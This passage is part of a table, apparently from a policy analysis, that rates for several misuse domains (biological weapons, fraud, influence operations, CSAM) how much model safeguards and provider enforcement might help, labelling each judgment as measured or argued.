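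| Biological weapons | Potentially large, because one success may be a disaster (argued); no significant help to novices from mid-2025 models (measured) | Small to moderate, mainly during preparation (argued) |
| Fraud | Small, because cheap substitutes can write the messages (argued) | Moderate to large where a scam needs repeated use of the model (argued) |
| Influence operations | Small, because a small open model can match a large one at persuasion (measured) | Moderate; hosts do find operations (measured), but the effect of bans is unknown (argued) |
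| CSAM on hosted services | Moderate; Grok's output fell after the paywall (measured) | Large if the company acts; Grok's account largely refused such edits after the update (measured) |
| CSAM from downloaded models | None for models already in circulation, but possibly large for the first model with a new ability (argued) | None over copies that people already hold (argued) |
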